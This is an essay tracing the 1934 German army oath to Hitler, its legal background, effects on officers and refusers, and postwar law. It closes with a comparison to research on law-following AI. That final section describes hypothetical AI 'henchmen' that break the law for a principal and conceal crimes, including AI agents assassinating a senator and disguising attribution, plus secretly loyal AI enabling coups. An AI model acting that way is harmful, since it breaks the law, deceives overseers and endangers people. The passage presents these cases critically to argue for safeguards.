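# The 1934 Führer Oath and the Case for AI That Follows Law Rather Than a Person

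## How the German army came to swear obedience to Hitler

In the Führer oath, German soldiers swore unconditional obedience to Adolf Hitler by name, from 2 August 1934 until the end of the Second World War. The oath comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because governments and armies are beginning to give work to AI agents, and someone has to decide whether those agents should put the law or a particular person first. Some people who favor the law cite the oath as a case in which a state's soldiers put a person first.

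On the day President Paul von Hindenburg died, the German army swore obedience to Hitler, using a new text that came from the army's own leadership. The soldiers' oath had stopped mentioning the constitution eight months earlier, and the older oath to the constitution had also included a promise to obey a person. People often shorten this history to the claim that Hitler made the army swear to him instead of to the constitution.

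### Soldiers' oaths before 1933

Neither a personal oath nor a promise of unconditional obedience was new to German soldiers in 1934. Under the text in force from 1831, a Prussian recruit promised to serve the king faithfully and honestly, to further his interests, and to follow his orders and the articles of war, a short code of duties that an officer had read out to him. Liberals campaigned for the army to swear to the constitution instead, but Prussia's constitution of 1850 expressly ruled this out. After unification in 1871, the imperial constitution obliged German troops to follow the Kaiser's orders unconditionally and required their oath to include that duty (for Bavarians, only in wartime). *Die Wehrmacht im Dritten Reich* (Absolon, 1969), a reference work on military law from the German Federal Archives, prints these texts.

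Wilhelm II released his soldiers and officials from their oath in November 1918, from exile in the Netherlands. Article 176 of the new republic's constitution, dated 11 August 1919, required all officials and members of the armed forces to swear an oath to the constitution. Three days later, President Friedrich Ebert prescribed the words. In the English version given in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The German Military and Hitler*, a soldier swore "loyalty to the Reich Constitution" and vowed to protect the country and its lawful institutions and to "obey the President and my superiors".

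The Weimar oath demanded obedience to people but named none of them. The president was whoever held that office under the constitution, to which the soldier had just sworn loyalty, so the same words applied to Hindenburg when he succeeded Ebert in 1925. The rules also required officers to take recruits through the relevant articles of the constitution before the ceremony, including those on the president's powers and the use of troops. Under these rules, a recruit who refused to swear faced no penalty, but his enlistment was void from the start.

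Much of the professional army's conservative leadership did not support the Weimar Republic, and many career soldiers found it disconcerting to swear an oath to a constitution, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Military Oaths*. To them, the 1934 oath looked in some respects like a return to normal.

### The constitution leaves the oath

Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. In March the Enabling Act gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without parliament. The cabinet used that power to pass a law on the oath on 1 December 1933, and Hindenburg, as president, signed a decree with the new wording the next day.

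The change needed a law because Article 176 was still in force. A decree alone would have contradicted it, as Absolon explains, and the government wanted a text that did not refer to the Weimar constitution. The government therefore first created a legal basis under the Enabling Act.

Soldiers now swore "by God this holy oath" to serve their people and fatherland loyally and honestly at all times and, as brave and obedient soldiers, to be ready to stake their lives. The oath no longer mentioned the constitution, the president, superiors or lawful institutions. It required soldiers to be obedient but did not say whom they should obey. It also restored the reference to God, which the 1919 text had omitted.

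Civil servants got a different oath on the same occasion. Like soldiers, they swore loyalty to people and fatherland, but they also promised to observe "constitution and laws". Soldiers were under no such oath for the next eight months.

The army's code of conduct changed next. The 1930 version had told soldiers that Germany was a republic, that they swore loyalty to its constitution, and that anyone who tried to change the constitution by force committed high treason. On 25 May 1934, with Hindenburg's approval, a new code replaced it. The new code, which every soldier had to learn by heart, no longer mentioned the constitution and charged the armed forces with protecting the people "united in National Socialism". By the summer of 1934, soldiers had lost their formal tie to the constitutional order but were not yet bound to an individual.

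### The army, the SA and the succession

The generals worried more about Hitler's private army, the SA, than about the constitution. The SA was the Nazi Party's paramilitary force and had nearly four million members by 1934. The Versailles treaty limited the German army to 100,000 men. Ernst Röhm, who led the SA, wanted it to absorb the Reichswehr, Germany's armed forces at the time, and become the new national army.

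Werner von Blomberg, the defence minister, was a general and a firm supporter of Hitler. He did not object to dictatorship, which he thought would make Germany a great military power again, but he would not give up the army's independence from the party. When Röhm set out his plan in a memorandum in February 1934, Blomberg told Hitler that the army would never accept it. Hitler ruled on 28 February that the Reichswehr would remain the country's main military force. Röhm kept pressing for his plan, and he and Blomberg traded insults in cabinet.

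Hitler settled the matter by having Röhm and other SA leaders murdered. The SS began the killings on 30 June 1934 and used the occasion to kill people with no connection to the SA, among them two generals, Kurt von Schleicher and Ferdinand von Bredow. The army's leaders accepted the two generals' deaths as part of a purge that secured the military's position in the new state and, in the judgement of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, helped to win them over.

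The succession to Hindenburg, who was 86 and in failing health, remained open. As commander-in-chief, he still had authority in the Reichswehr that even Hitler had to respect. For example, Werner von Fritsch became head of the army at the start of 1934 although Hitler and Blomberg both opposed him. Hindenburg pushed the appointment through, according to a 1938 statement by Fritsch that appears in German History in Documents and Images, which is also the source for Hitler's and Blomberg's opposition. Fritsch added that General Walter von Reichenau, who ran Blomberg's ministerial office, had wanted the command himself. Fritsch was not neutral about a rival, but his account fits what else is known about Reichenau, the senior officer closest to the Nazis.

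Some conservatives hoped that Hindenburg's death would bring back the monarchy, and the traditional personal oath with it. The interior minister ruled out a restoration on 2 February 1934, when he told the state governments to dissolve all monarchist associations. No other candidate for head of state had emerged when Hindenburg fell gravely ill at the end of July.

### From 1 to 20 August 1934

Hitler flew back from Bayreuth, visited the dying Hindenburg in East Prussia on 1 August and returned to Berlin the same day. His cabinet met at half past nine that evening. The minutes survive in the Bundesarchiv's *Ministerbesprechung vom 1. August 1934, 21.30 Uhr*. Hitler first told his ministers that the doctors gave Hindenburg 24 hours at most. The cabinet then approved a law that would merge the offices of president and chancellor when the president died. Whether it had the power to do so is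 discussed later. Göring proposed that all the ministers sign the law because of its importance, and all did except one who was ill. Hitler said it was important to him that the people confirm it, and the interior minister suggested holding a vote on 19 August.

Blomberg then told the cabinet that he intended to have the soldiers swear an oath to "the Führer and Reich Chancellor Adolf Hitler" immediately after the president's death. The minutes record no reply or vote.

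The draft law attached to those minutes passes the president's powers to "the Führer and Reich Chancellor", naming only the offices. The published law makes a small change by adding Hitler's name. In the Virginia Holocaust Museum's translation, the powers pass to "the Fuehrer and Reich Chancellor, Adolph Hitler". A few hours later, the oath also named him.

Hindenburg died at nine in the morning on 2 August. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, read the law on the radio at ten. Hindenburg's death also triggered Blomberg's order, which his ministry had ready, and officers and men throughout the Reichswehr swore the new oath that same day. They then cheered their new commander-in-chief, and the two national anthems followed. Commanders told the troops that Blomberg had reported to Hitler that the swearing-in was complete.

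On 19 August Germans voted on whether to approve the merger of the two offices. Official figures put turnout at 95.7 per cent of an electorate of 45.5 million, with 38.4 million votes in favour and 4.3 million against, or 89.9 per cent and 10.1 per cent of valid votes. *Die Volksabstimmung über das Staatsoberhaupt des Deutschen Reichs am 19. August 1934* gives district returns ranging from 96.0 per cent in favour in East Prussia to 81.5 per cent in Berlin. A vote held by a dictatorship seven weeks after a wave of political murders is poor evidence of what Germans wanted, though more than four million people still voted no. The vote did not cover the oath, which the army had sworn seventeen days earlier.

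On 20 August the government issued a statute on the swearing-in of officials and soldiers, which adopted the wording soldiers had already used on 2 August and repealed the law and decree of December 1933. For the eighteen days between, the law still prescribed an oath to people and fatherland, although the whole army had sworn a different one on a minister's order.

The US Holocaust Memorial Museum says the oath became law in July 1935, but the statute, dated 20 August 1934, is in the official law gazette's volume for that year. The confusion probably comes from an amending law of 20 July 1935, which changed only Hitler's military title in the oath. Two months earlier, a new defence law had made him "supreme commander" and given Blomberg, as war minister, the title of "commander-in-chief" that Hitler had previously held.

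### What the new words bound people to

Apart from that title, the text stayed the same until 1945. Each soldier swore by God to give "unconditional obedience" to "the Führer of the German Reich and people, Adolf Hitler", commander-in-chief of the armed forces, and to be ready, as a brave soldier, to risk his life for this oath at any time.

| | August 1919 | December 1933 | August 1934 |
|---|---|---|---|
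| Soldiers swear loyalty to | the constitution | people and fatherland | nothing apart from Hitler |
| Soldiers promise to obey | the president and their superiors | nobody specified | Adolf Hitler, unconditionally |
| Civil servants swear loyalty to | the constitution | people and fatherland | Adolf Hitler |
| Civil servants promise to respect | the laws | the constitution and the laws | the laws |

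The soldiers' oath of 1934 was narrower even than the royal oath it resembled. A Prussian recruit had sworn to his king and to a written code, the articles of war, but soldiers taking the Führer oath swore only to Hitler. The oath named him and mentioned his positions only to describe him. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Adolf Hitler* points out that soldiers did not swear "even to the office of the head of state".

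An oath to a person lapses when that person dies, so each new leader needs a new one. Under the Weimar oath, a soldier's obedience had passed from one president to the next without any further swearing-in. In a secret document of December 1934, Hitler named Göring as his successor. Göring was to have the government, the armed forces, the SA and the SS swear an oath to him personally immediately after Hitler's death.

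The Weimar rules had treated a recruit who refused to swear the oath as someone who had never joined. An October 1936 order from Blomberg's ministry instead described him as a man who "rebels against the Führer" and commits military disobedience.

The civil servants' oath still referred to the law. From 20 August 1934 they swore, in a single sentence, to be loyal and obedient to Hitler, to observe the laws and to fulfil their official duties conscientiously. In Baden, the order *Vereidigung der öffentlichen Beamten* (1934) sent this wording to every state office, municipality and public body and instructed them to swear in serving officials without delay. Ministers became subject to a similar oath in October.

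The oath gave officials no guidance on what to do if Hitler's orders conflicted with the laws. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Oaths of Loyalty for All State Officials* suggests that many people at the time would not have seen the problem. On this reading, the oath presented Hitler's will as identical with the nation's, so his will could not by definition contradict the duty to observe the law, and law and official duty even seemed to limit his authority. A conscientious official might plausibly have reassured himself this way, but the reasoning offered little protection in practice because, as Absolon notes, lawyers could soon argue that an order from Hitler ranked with a statute or above it. This reassurance was never available to soldiers, whose oath did not mention the laws.

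### Whose idea it was

The evidence suggests that Blomberg and Reichenau, rather than Hitler, took the first step toward the oath. Many generals later claimed that it was Hitler's idea, and short accounts still say so. For instance, *The Reichswehr Swears an Oath of Allegiance to Adolf Hitler*, from German History in Documents and Images, says that Hitler "had the Reichswehr swear" to him because he needed absolute control of the armed forces for his plans of expansion. It is right that he needed this control.

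The US Holocaust Memorial Museum also credits the military leadership, citing as proof a letter in which a "surprised" Hitler thanked Blomberg for the oath. The letter is weak evidence because Hitler wrote it on 20 August and had been present when Blomberg announced his plan on the evening of 1 August. He could also have been thanking Blomberg for something he had asked for. The cabinet minutes are better evidence, since they show the defence minister presenting the oath as his own intention before the generals had any reason to shift the blame. The minutes don't rule out an earlier private conversation. Absolon reports only that Reichenau is said to have drafted the wording.

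Blomberg and Reichenau offered Hitler a personal oath in the hope that it would create a special bond between him and the army and draw him away from the Nazi Party. The purge in June had shown that he was willing to choose the army over the SA, and they meant the oath to make that choice permanent. The generals were also ambitious, and wanted Hitler's favour and a say in how the army would fit into the Nazi state.

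Hitler's letter reads like his side of the deal. Officers and soldiers had pledged themselves "to the new state in my person", he wrote, and in return he would always consider it his highest duty to defend the existence and inviolability of the armed forces. He promised to make them the nation's only bearer of arms, as Blomberg had wanted since Röhm's memorandum.

The two promises were very unequal, however. Every man in the ranks swore unconditional obedience before God, in an oath that soon became part of a statute, while Hitler gave his promise only in a letter. Nothing in the oath made the soldiers' obedience depend on whether he kept his word, and he broke it when the SS, which had carried out the June killings, later built armed divisions of its own.

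Krausnick (1955), in *Vorgeschichte und Beginn des militärischen Widerstandes gegen Hitler*, found that the oath failed to create full trust between the army and the party, and that ill feeling between their leaders returned within the next half-year. Ian Kershaw, in his biography *Hitler, 1889–1936: Hubris*, also traces the oath to Blomberg and Reichenau, who hoped to bind Hitler to the army. By Kershaw's account, Blomberg admitted years later that he had not thought through the oath's full implications at the time.

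## What the oath did to those who swore it

Most German officers went on obeying Hitler until May 1945, including many who disliked him or knew the war was lost. Afterwards, a good number gave the oath as their reason. It is hard to know how far to believe them, because they also had careers, political aims and families to protect.

### How an oath binds

Legally, an oath added little to a soldier's or official's duties. According to Conze's history of political oaths in Germany, *»Ich schwöre Treue …«* (2020), German authorities punished the offence a person had committed and almost never the broken oath itself. Governments wanted oaths because they hoped to appeal to people's consciences. The person swearing made a promise before God or his own conscience, and in the German tradition anyone who broke his oath also lost his honour. An officer who refused an order from Hitler would therefore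 be breaking his word in front of comrades who had sworn the same oath.

In medieval oaths, a lord and his follower promised each other loyalty, and a lord who broke his promise could lose his claim to obedience. Kleyser (2004), a colonel in today's German army, points out in the lecture *Führereid und Attentat* that the 1934 text demanded obedience without mentioning loyalty, unlike almost every earlier German oath. In his view, this removed the ethical basis of the duty to obey. Under the Weimar oath, a soldier who doubted an order from the president could also check it against the constitution, but after August 1934 he had only his own conscience to weigh against an explicit promise to obey.

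The oath could also be a relief, because a man who had sworn unconditional obedience could tell himself that the responsibility lay with whoever gave the orders. In *The Rise and Fall of the Third Reich*, the American journalist William Shirer wrote that the oath "enabled an even greater number of officers to excuse themselves" from responsibility for crimes they committed on Hitler's orders. The passage appears in Facing History & Ourselves' *Pledging Allegiance* (2016).

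### Evidence that the oath held officers back

Some officers took the oath very seriously at the time. The day before he swore it, Heinz Guderian, later famous as a tank commander, wrote to his wife that the oath would have grave consequences and that the army was used to keeping its oaths. Ludwig Beck, who became chief of the army's general staff and then a leader of the resistance, called the day he swore it the blackest of his life. Kleyser quotes both men, but he thinks most of the officer corps felt no more than a certain unease.

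Several people who knew the generals during the war believed the generals still felt bound by the oath. In *Witness to Barbarism*, an interviewer asks Ewald Reynitz, a stenographer at Hitler's military conferences, why the generals carried out orders that made no sense. He answers, "the oath and the chain of command". Adolf Heusinger, who ran the army's operations department and later became the Bundeswehr's first inspector general, wrote about a fictional general in April 1945 who cannot decide whether Hitler's abuse of the oath has freed him from it. The general has told his soldiers a hundred times that the oath is sacred, and he does not see how he could break it and still demand their obedience. Heusinger published this after the war, when he had his own conduct to explain.

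Robert Kane argues in *Disobedience and Conspiracy in the German Army* that the oath had a strong psychological effect on a proud officer corps with a long history of obedience. He points to the majority who carried out Hitler's orders to the end of a war they knew they were losing. But the tradition of obedience could have produced the same conduct without the oath. When a conspirator sounded him out in 1943, Field Marshal Erich von Manstein reportedly replied that Prussian field marshals do not mutiny. He was appealing to that tradition, and his reason would have applied under any oath.

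### The conspirators of 20 July 1944

The officers who tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944 had to take the oath into account. His death would release every soldier from it at once, so officers who would not break their word could join the coup.

Claus von Stauffenberg's bomb exploded at Hitler's headquarters but did not kill him. General Erich Fellgiebel, one of the conspirators, told Berlin by telephone, "Something terrible has happened – the Führer is alive". General Friedrich Fromm, who commanded the reserve army, had been willing to cooperate if he was certain Hitler was dead. He refused when he learned that Hitler had survived, and later that day he arrested the plot's leaders. Major Otto Ernst Remer, whose guard battalion had begun sealing off the government district on the conspirators' orders, turned against them after Hitler spoke to him by telephone.

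Fromm's and Remer's behavior that day does not show how much the oath mattered. The oath may have held them back, but men who simply feared joining a coup against a living dictator would have behaved the same way.

Beck had justified disobedience by the summer of 1938, when he was trying to prevent a war over Czechoslovakia. He wrote that a soldier's obedience ends where conscience and responsibility forbid him to carry out an order. He wanted the generals to resign together, which would have made war impossible. They did not, and in August he stepped down alone. According to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *Paths Leading to July 20, 1944*, he then came to see removing Hitler as the only way to avert war. Johann Adolf von Kielmansegg, an officer whom the Gestapo imprisoned after the plot and who later became a NATO commander, returned to the older idea of an oath as a mutual bond.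 He argued that the duty to obey lapses when a ruler stops upholding the legal order. Neither man rejected obedience in general, and the conspirators could not have done so, because they needed troops to obey them.

Accounts differ on how much the oath troubled the conspirators. The military historian von Groote (1964) held that it played an essential part in the preparations. Kleyser, relying on the few surviving statements, thinks the killing troubled them more than breaking the oath. The evidence is thin because conspirators destroyed their papers or wrote them to mislead. Kielmansegg made notes in his cell for the Gestapo to read, and said in 1964 that without an explanation they would make him look like a loyal follower of Hitler as late as autumn 1944.

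In 1952 a West German court ruled on the conspirators' conduct. Remer, by then a politician in a far-right party, had called them traitors during an election campaign, and the prosecutor Fritz Bauer charged him with defaming them. Expert witnesses testified about the oath, according to the Kreisau-Initiative, and Time's *Heroes or Traitors?* reported that theologians told the court Christians were justified in ridding their nation of tyrants. Landesbildungsserver Baden-Württemberg's *Gehorsam und Eidbruch* reprints Bauer's argument that a state which commits tens of thousands of murders a day gives everyone a right of self-defence and cannot be the victim of high treason. On this view the soldiers' oath hardly matters, because such a state has no claim on anyone's loyalty. The court sentenced Remer to three months in prison and found that the resistance had been lawful. Lexikon der politischen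 Strafprozesse's *Otto Ernst Remer* (2016) treats that finding as a turning point in how West Germany regarded the conspirators.

### Other reasons to obey

Much of the generals' obedience can be explained without the oath. On 3 February 1933, four days after becoming chancellor, Hitler told the top military leaders that he planned to establish a dictatorship, rebuild the armed forces, recover lost territory and wage war. Many of them distrusted his radicalism. But they shared his aims of cancelling the Versailles treaty, expanding the army and destroying what they saw as a communist threat, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. Rearmament also meant rapid promotion for officers who had spent years in a small army.

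Hitler also paid his commanders. *Black Marks* (Goda, 2000) examines the large secret payments he made to senior officers during the war. Almost all of these officers benefited in some way after mid-1940. Guderian, who had written solemnly about the oath, accepted a country estate in annexed Polish territory. These wartime payments cannot explain why officers obeyed in the 1930s, and a man who felt bound by his oath might also have accepted them. But they make it harder to believe that honour alone kept these men obedient.

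Kleyser lists more than a dozen other doubts among officers who considered joining the resistance. They feared for their families and friends, expected the SS to take over if Hitler died, worried about a civil war in the middle of a world war, and did not want the public to blame them for defeat as it had blamed others after 1918. He thinks the main obstacle was that they could not accept, or did not see, that the government itself had become criminal.

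Kleyser also quotes Count Schwerin, a retired general from the conspirators' circle. In the early 1950s Schwerin said that most of the generals had played up the oath only after the war, to excuse their failure to act. Schwerin had little need of an excuse himself and may have judged his colleagues harshly, but generals writing memoirs at the time had an obvious motive to play up the oath.

Conze, who mainly studied civil servants, concludes that the oath never secured loyalty by itself and that its effect on an individual can rarely be known. The same is probably true of officers. The oath probably mattered most to officers who already doubted Hitler, because it gave them an honourable reason to do nothing, while those who shared his aims would have followed him without it.

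### People who refused

Very few people refused to swear the oath. García Pelegrín (2022), in *Franz Reinisch*, reports that recent studies have found about twenty Catholics and nine Protestants who refused, out of 18 million men in the Wehrmacht. The count excludes Jehovah's Witnesses, who rejected military service altogether.

Martin Gauger, a 29-year-old public prosecutor, was required to swear the civil servants' version of the oath. He was appalled by the murders of 30 June 1934 and by the law the government passed to declare them legal. In August the Gestapo locked up his father, a pastor, for a day because he had urged readers of his church magazine to vote against merging the offices of president and chancellor. On 25 August Gauger told the president of the regional court in Wuppertal that his conscience did not allow him to swear, and on 7 September the Prussian justice minister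 dismissed him. In a letter explaining himself to his brother, printed in Böhm (1997), *»Die Entscheidung konnte mir niemand abnehmen ...«*, Gauger wrote that if he swore unlimited loyalty and obedience to a man bound by no law, he would believe that the blood of the murdered had come upon his head.

Martin Gauger lost his career but kept his freedom, and worked as a lawyer for the Protestant opposition to Nazi control of the church. His death followed from a later refusal, in 1940, to serve in what he considered a war of aggression. He fled by swimming across the Rhine to the Netherlands a day before the German invasion, but a military patrol caught him. The SS held him at Buchenwald and then murdered him in the gas chamber at Pirna-Sonnenstein, as the Buchenwald Memorial's *Martin Gauger* recounts.

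An employee of a defence plant faced nearly the same choice in 1935. The American writer Milton Mayer interviewed him, and the interview appears in Facing History & Ourselves' *Do You Take the Oath?*. The man first refused to swear, and his employer gave him 24 hours to think it over. If he had kept refusing, he would have lost his job and any chance of another, though not his liberty. He decided that he could help Jewish and other friends only if he kept his position, so he swore with the private reservation that no government could override his conscience. The official who administered the oath took no interest in the reservation. The man later thought that his education had only made it easier for him to rationalise what he did.

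Refusal was punished much more harshly in wartime. Franz Reinisch, an Austrian priest, reported to his barracks a day late in April 1942 and declared at once that he would not swear to Hitler, whom he regarded as a criminal. A military court sentenced him to death in July, and he was beheaded on 21 August. Josef Mayr-Nusser, a Catholic from South Tyrol, refused the SS's own oath to Hitler on 4 October 1944. Independent Catholic News' *Pax Christi welcomes beatification of conscientious objector Josef Mayr-Nusser* says that he was sentenced to death, while Stol.it's *Josef Mayr Nusser* says only that an SS court ordered his transfer to Dachau. Both say that he died in a cattle wagon at Erlangen on the way there.

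Fear of execution can explain why so few soldiers refused during the war, but it explains less about August 1934, when an official like Gauger risked dismissal. Most people probably saw no reason to refuse. Peter Sauerbruch, who later joined the resistance, recalled that as a young officer he and others trusted their superiors and never imagined that anyone could demand something unlawful of them.

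### The oath at Nuremberg

The Allied charter of August 1945 that created the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg ruled out obedience as a defence. Under Article 8, a defendant who had acted on the orders of his government or a superior was still responsible, though the judges could reduce his punishment because of them. In 1946 the judges refused to do this for Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, head of the armed forces high command, because his crimes were so shocking and extensive. They said the true test was whether "moral choice was in fact possible".

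The judges declined to declare the General Staff and High Command a criminal organisation because they did not regard it as an organisation. But they wrote that many of these officers had made "a mockery of the soldier's oath of obedience". The generals said they had had to obey when that suited their defence, but said they had disobeyed when prosecutors confronted them with Hitler's crimes. Their claim to have disobeyed is hard to reconcile with the idea that the oath left them no choice.

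An American tribunal at Nuremberg tried leaders of the SS killing squads in 1947 and 1948. It held that a soldier is "a reasoning agent" and that nobody expects him to respond like a piece of machinery. It also cited section 47 of Germany's military penal code, which remained in force throughout the war. Under that section, a subordinate shared the guilt for an order if he knew that it aimed at a crime. Legally, therefore, German soldiers never had the unlimited duty to obey that their oath described.

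### Oaths and orders since 1945

West Germans argued from 1952 to 1956 about whether soldiers should swear an oath at all. In the oath they adopted, which is still in force, career and fixed-term soldiers swear to serve the Federal Republic of Germany loyally and to defend bravely the law and freedom of the German people. It names no individual and contains no promise of obedience. Kleyser describes it as an express tie to the constitution, but the oath does not mention the constitution. The Soldiers Act of 1956 creates that tie by obliging soldiers to uphold the free democratic order. East Germany, by contrast, had its soldiers swear "unconditional obedience" to their military superiors in 1956.

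Under Section 11 of the Soldiers Act, Bundeswehr soldiers must normally carry out orders fully, conscientiously and without delay. They may ignore an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose, and they must not obey one if doing so would be a crime. A soldier who obeys such an order is guilty if he recognised the crime, or if it was obvious from the circumstances he knew about.

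American officers swear to "support and defend the Constitution", and their oath does not mention the president. Enlisted personnel make the same promise and also swear to obey the orders of the president and their officers "according to regulations and the Uniform Code of Military Justice", the US military's criminal law. The Weimar oath also put the constitution first and obedience to the president second, but the American enlisted oath includes the legal limit in the promise to obey.

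The officers' text dates from the Civil War. From 1790 to 1862, soldiers swore allegiance to the United States without mentioning the Constitution. After many of them left to fight for the Confederacy, Congress wrote a stricter oath, which it shortened in 1868. Chapa (2021), a US Air Force officer and philosopher, stresses that the oath binds people to a document rather than to their own idea of America. He gives the example of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, for which prosecutors had charged more than 700 people, at least 81 of them current or former members of the military. He has no doubt that the attackers believed they were defending the country. Those who had served had sworn to the Constitution, but they still tried to disrupt a procedure that it prescribes.

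US military law punishes disobedience only if the order was lawful. Courts-martial presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. A soldier who carries out an unlawful order cannot use obedience as a defense if he knew the order was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. In less obvious cases, a soldier who refuses an order risks punishment, because a military judge may later rule that it was lawful.

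## The argument for AI agents that put law before their principal

A soldier who receives an illegal order decides what to do, and a court may judge him later, whereas an AI agent's response depends largely on how its developers trained it before anyone gave the order. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and two colleagues argue that developers should build agents that serve their principals only within the law. They think this matters most in government, where agents could act with the power of the state.

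### Two kinds of loyal agent

An AI agent here means a system that can do anything a person can do at a computer, as competently as a human expert. The agent is loyal if it consistently follows its principal's instructions and acts for the principal's benefit. This definition leaves open what a loyal agent will do when its principal orders something illegal, or when an illegal shortcut would serve the principal's goals. A law-following AI refuses the order and does not take the shortcut, while an AI henchman breaks the law if doing so serves its principal on balance.

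A good henchman still obeys the law most of the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who obeys traffic laws because he could lose far more from a police stop than he would gain by speeding. The henchman weighs what its principal would gain from a crime against what the principal would probably lose, given the chance of getting caught and the size of the penalty. If courts made principals pay for the harm their agents cause, a henchman would avoid harm that investigators could easily trace. It would not have this reason to hold back if nobody could detect the crime, or if its principal were immune from punishment.

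Human accomplices are less dependable than AI henchmen because they act on impulse and may testify against their boss in return for a lighter sentence. An AI henchman would face no prison sentence, and its memory may be erasable. It might also hide a crime from its principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about it. Most people would not want such an agent, but O'Keefe and colleagues expect healthy demand because every legal constraint limits what an agent can do for its principal.

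The law on human agents does not require this kind of loyalty. Under American agency law, an agent has a duty to obey only lawful instructions, and one who breaks the law on a principal's orders is personally liable. These rules assume that the agent already has legal duties of his own. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights or making them legal persons. They do not insist that agents obey every law, and they care much more that an agent never commits murder, or violates the constitution when it works for the state, than that it never jaywalks. They are also open to letting agents run some legal risk in doubtful cases.

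### The bad man and the internal point of view

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that anyone who wants to know what the law is should look at it as a "bad man" does. The bad man cares only about what will happen to him if he breaks a rule. An AI henchman treats the law in much the same way, except that it considers the consequences for its principal rather than itself.

The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart described a different attitude, which he called the internal point of view. Someone who takes it uses the law as a standard for judging his own conduct and other people's. He does not have to think that every law is morally right. He and the bad man may behave the same way while the police are nearby, but they differ when breaking the law would be safe and profitable.

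O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a machine can really hold such an attitude. Their proposal needs only an agent that behaves as if it does. Every society has bad men, but in their view nobody has to build or use bad agents.

### A president orders a killing

Their main example is set in 2032. President Palmer is running for re-election against Senator Stephens and would much rather face his running mate, against whom she polls better. By then the American military uses many AI advisers. Some can pass the president's orders down the chain of command, so that she keeps control of the armed forces if she cannot reach the defence secretary in a crisis. Palmer uses one of these advisers to secretly order "Cyber SEAL Team Six", a group of AI agents that carries out sensitive cyber operations, to assassinate Stephens.

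The agents research his travel plans and find that his self-driving campaign bus will cross the Mackinac Bridge in Michigan. They hack the bus and steer it off the bridge, killing everyone on board. To hide who did it, they route their communications through anonymous relays and imitate the coding style of foreign hackers.

A human soldier would have a duty to refuse this order, because carrying it out would be murder under military law. Palmer might still expect to escape punishment. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a president has absolute immunity from prosecution for conduct within his exclusive constitutional powers. In the dissent that inspired the example, Justice Sonia Sotomayor read the ruling as possibly covering an order to kill a rival. Other lawyers dispute that reading, but a president who accepted it might give such an order.

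Palmer's immunity would also remove a henchman's usual reason for caution, since a henchman avoids crimes only to protect its principal. A law-following agent would still refuse the president's order because it is illegal, whether or not anyone can prosecute her for giving it. In this story, human officers still serve throughout the military, but Palmer can bypass all of them.

O'Keefe and colleagues also describe a more ordinary abuse, in a prison. A prisoner needs daily medicine for a month to save his eyesight. After he is rude to a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's sight. He can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he could not sue it, because it is not a "person" under that law. The staff would not be liable either,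 since the agent deceived them, and some states are almost completely immune from lawsuits, so the prisoner would get nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues want government AI agents to refuse illegal acts in the first place mainly because penalties after the event work badly against the state and do not deter a machine.

### Why a dictator needs people who may refuse

An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs the army, the police, the security services and the bureaucracy to cooperate. Their staff may refuse, and workers elsewhere can resist in ways that make a coup less profitable. O'Keefe and colleagues regard this dependence on a varied and imperfectly loyal workforce as a significant protection against tyranny. A leader who replaced those workers with AI henchmen would need far fewer people to cooperate.

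Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) develop the same argument at length in *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They distinguish singular loyalty, where AI systems openly serve one person or a small group, from secret loyalty, which developers conceal. A leader could benefit from singular loyalty without automating a whole army. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Such small forces succeed only if the rest of the military does not intervene, so a leader with a few loyal robot units would still have to deter or deceive the human ones.

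Davidson and colleagues do not expect singular loyalty to be the default, because the public and other officials will press for military systems that follow the law. But they describe a way it might still come about. Military officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers during rising tension with a rival country. The head of state insists that the robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. In the rush, the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which takes priority when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out his illegal orders in some situations, including orders that help him seize power.

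This scenario could happen even if nobody is planning a coup when the robots go into service. The head of state is entitled to command the army, and his request sounds reasonable. The developers also face difficult decisions about how much legal risk a robot should accept and what it should do in a constitutional crisis when the authorities disagree about what is legal. A robot may also have too little information about recent events to tell whether an order is lawful, and its commanders could give it false information.

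Davidson and colleagues imagine something similar in the civil service. A popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will give priority to his directives, with minimal checks on whether those directives are legal. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let him go ahead. The resignations are a form of refusal, but they help him, because he can fill the empty posts with AI systems loyal to him.

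These cases are invented, so they show how a coup could happen but not how likely one is. They rest on a better supported historical premise, that rulers have needed other people's cooperation and soldiers have sometimes refused to help with coups.

### The comparison with 1934

O'Keefe and colleagues draw on American constitutional principles to make this political argument, and Davidson and colleagues draw on research into coups and democratic decline. Neither group uses the Führer oath as a premise, though it can illustrate their reasoning.

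An AI agent's closest counterpart to an oath is the combination of training and written rules that determines whom it obeys. The order in which those rules rank the law and the principal corresponds to the oath's wording, so each of the oaths described earlier resembles a different agent design.

| Oath | What the person swore | Closest AI design |
|---|---|---|
| German soldiers, 1919 | Loyalty to the constitution, then obedience to the president and superiors | An agent that follows both, with the law listed first |
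| German civil servants, August 1934 | Obedience to Hitler and observance of the laws | The robots in Davidson and colleagues' scenario |
| German soldiers, August 1934 | Unconditional obedience to Hitler | A singularly loyal system |
| American enlisted personnel today | Obedience to the president according to regulations and military law | A law-following AI |

The robot scenario is therefore closer to the civil servants' oath, which left conflicts between Hitler and the laws unresolved, than to the soldiers' oath. If a developer copied the civil servants' wording, an agent whose principal's orders conflicted with the law would do whatever its training happened to favour.

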